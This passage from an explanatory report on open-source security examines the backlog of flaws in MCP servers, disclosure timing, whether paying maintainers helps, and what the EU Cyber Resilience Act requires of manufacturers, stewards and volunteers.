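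In the sample, people examined about five reports for each real flaw, and would have had to examine about 25 without the second model. If each report takes half an hour, checking all 15,000 would take one person around four years. Newer models probably raise fewer false alarms than Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. That reduces the checking, but somebody still has to repair the real flaws.

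One researcher can now find security flaws faster than many maintainers can respond. *Exposed by Design* tested 414 live MCP servers and produced 68 security advisories in about ten weeks, or roughly one a day. If repairs take 64 days on average, as the figures from Shi and colleagues suggest, a researcher who kept up that pace would have about 62 flaws awaiting repair at any time, and ten such researchers would have about 620.

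The study gave maintainers at least 90 days before publishing. If the average repair time were the same and each open flaw had the same chance of being fixed each day, about 17 of the 68 flaws would still be open when that period ended. Publication would then alert attackers as well as users to those flaws. Most of the servers' authors are individuals, and many have no security contact or procedure for handling reports.

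People who find flaws can help by sending a tested repair with the report, as the Datadog engineer did for the Postgres server. Safer defaults can prevent whole groups of flaws. Of the 414 servers, 380 lacked OAuth, a standard login system. *Exposed by Design* recommends that MCP SDKs require OAuth for remote servers unless the developer turns it off. Some of the 380 used keys instead, and a server that offers only public data may not need a login, but the new default would protect future servers without relying on each author to set up a login.

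### Does paying maintainers improve security?

The evidence on whether paying maintainers improves maintenance is thin. In *How to Not Get Rich*, Overney, Meinicke and colleagues (2020) found 25,885 GitHub projects that asked for donations, but no clear evidence that receiving them affected how active a project was. Many donations are small, so this doesn't show that a salary would have no effect.

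In a 2024 survey by Tidelift, a company that paid maintainers on behalf of its customers, paid maintainers were 55% more likely than unpaid ones to follow important security and maintenance practices. Tidelift had a commercial interest in that result. Money also tends to go to established projects, which might have followed those practices anyway. A fund with more suitable applicants than it can support could test whether funding makes a difference by choosing among them at random, then comparing how fast the funded and unfunded projects fix flaws.

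Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency pays for agreed maintenance work on particular open-source projects, while Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, has paid for security staff at the Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI. Funding registry staff can protect users of abandoned packages too, because the staff can quarantine a malicious release even if no maintainer responds.

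MCP belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation launched in December 2025 and which works on shared standards for agents, including their security. It had 305 member organisations by October 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), but that number doesn't show how much money reaches maintainers. The protocol is also only the top layer of the supply chain. Even a well-funded SDK relies on packages such as `isexe`, and most MCP servers are independent projects.

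Funders could support the packages that servers share, since funding every server would be impractical. A $10,000 grant for each of the 91 packages that version 1.25.1 of the TypeScript SDK depends on would cost $910,000 and could benefit every server built on that version. The same grant for each of the 21,643 servers in the official registry would cost $216 million. A fund could also keep a smaller reserve for emergencies, such as paying someone to publish a completed fix for an abandoned server that people still download.

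### What does the Cyber Resilience Act require?

Governments can require companies that profit from software to maintain it. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act does this for software and connected devices sold in the EU, including those from companies based elsewhere. It became law in December 2024 and took effect in stages after that.

Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are exploiting, and any severe security incident. They must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning about the flaw or incident, and more detail within 72 hours. This duty also covers products already on the market before that date.

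The main duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to design products securely, check the components they use and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. If they find a flaw in an open-source component, they must tell its maintainer and share any fix they have written. Breaking the most important rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

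Suppose a company sells the office agent in the EU and the author of the agent's database server stops maintaining it. The company would still have a duty to deal with flaws in its product, so it would have to repair the server, replace it or pay someone to maintain it.

The Act also requires manufacturers to keep a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product, but the list only has to cover top-level dependencies. A list that met the minimum could therefore omit `isexe`, which a lockfile would include.

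Open-source stewards have lighter duties. These are organisations, such as foundations, that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use without being its manufacturer. They must have a security policy, cooperate with authorities and report some exploited flaws and incidents, but they don't face fines. The article that sets out their duties applies from December 2027.

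An individual who publishes a free MCP server and doesn't make money from it normally has no duties under the Act, because they aren't supplying it commercially and only an organisation can be a steward. Accepting donations without seeking a profit doesn't change this. Selling the server, or charging more than cost for support, could make the author a manufacturer.

The Act covers processing on a remote server when a product needs it to perform one of its functions and the product's manufacturer is responsible for that processing. It generally doesn't cover independent online services, although other EU security law may. Two MCP servers with the same code could therefore fall under different rules, depending on whether the customer installs the software or only connects to it.

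### Could the duties drive volunteers away?

Open-source organisations objected to drafts of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. In 2023 the Python Software Foundation warned that the proposed wording could make it responsible for products that companies built with Python. A volunteer who risked a large fine would have had good reason to stop publishing. The final Act addresses much of this objection by exempting non-commercial software and creating a separate category for open-source stewards.

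Volunteers may still leave because they misunderstand the law or grow tired of requests from companies. Once manufacturers must check their components, the author of a popular package could receive hundreds of security questionnaires. The Act doesn't oblige an unpaid author to answer them, but some may not feel confident enough to ignore them. Companies could also replace volunteer-run packages with commercial ones, leaving fewer people with a reason to contribute fixes.

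But the same duties could also give companies a reason to help. A manufacturer that has promised five years of updates may find it cheaper to pay a component's maintainer than to replace the component, and it must share any repair it writes with the project. We don't yet know whether companies will mostly send money and repairs or questionnaires, because the duty to check components hasn't begun.

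A volunteer who wants to earn a living from the work is a more difficult case. Selling support is one of the most direct ways to fund maintenance, but it can turn the author into a manufacturer with legal duties that one person may struggle to meet. Grants and donations carry less of this risk, so funders could pay for maintenance without requiring the author to start a business.
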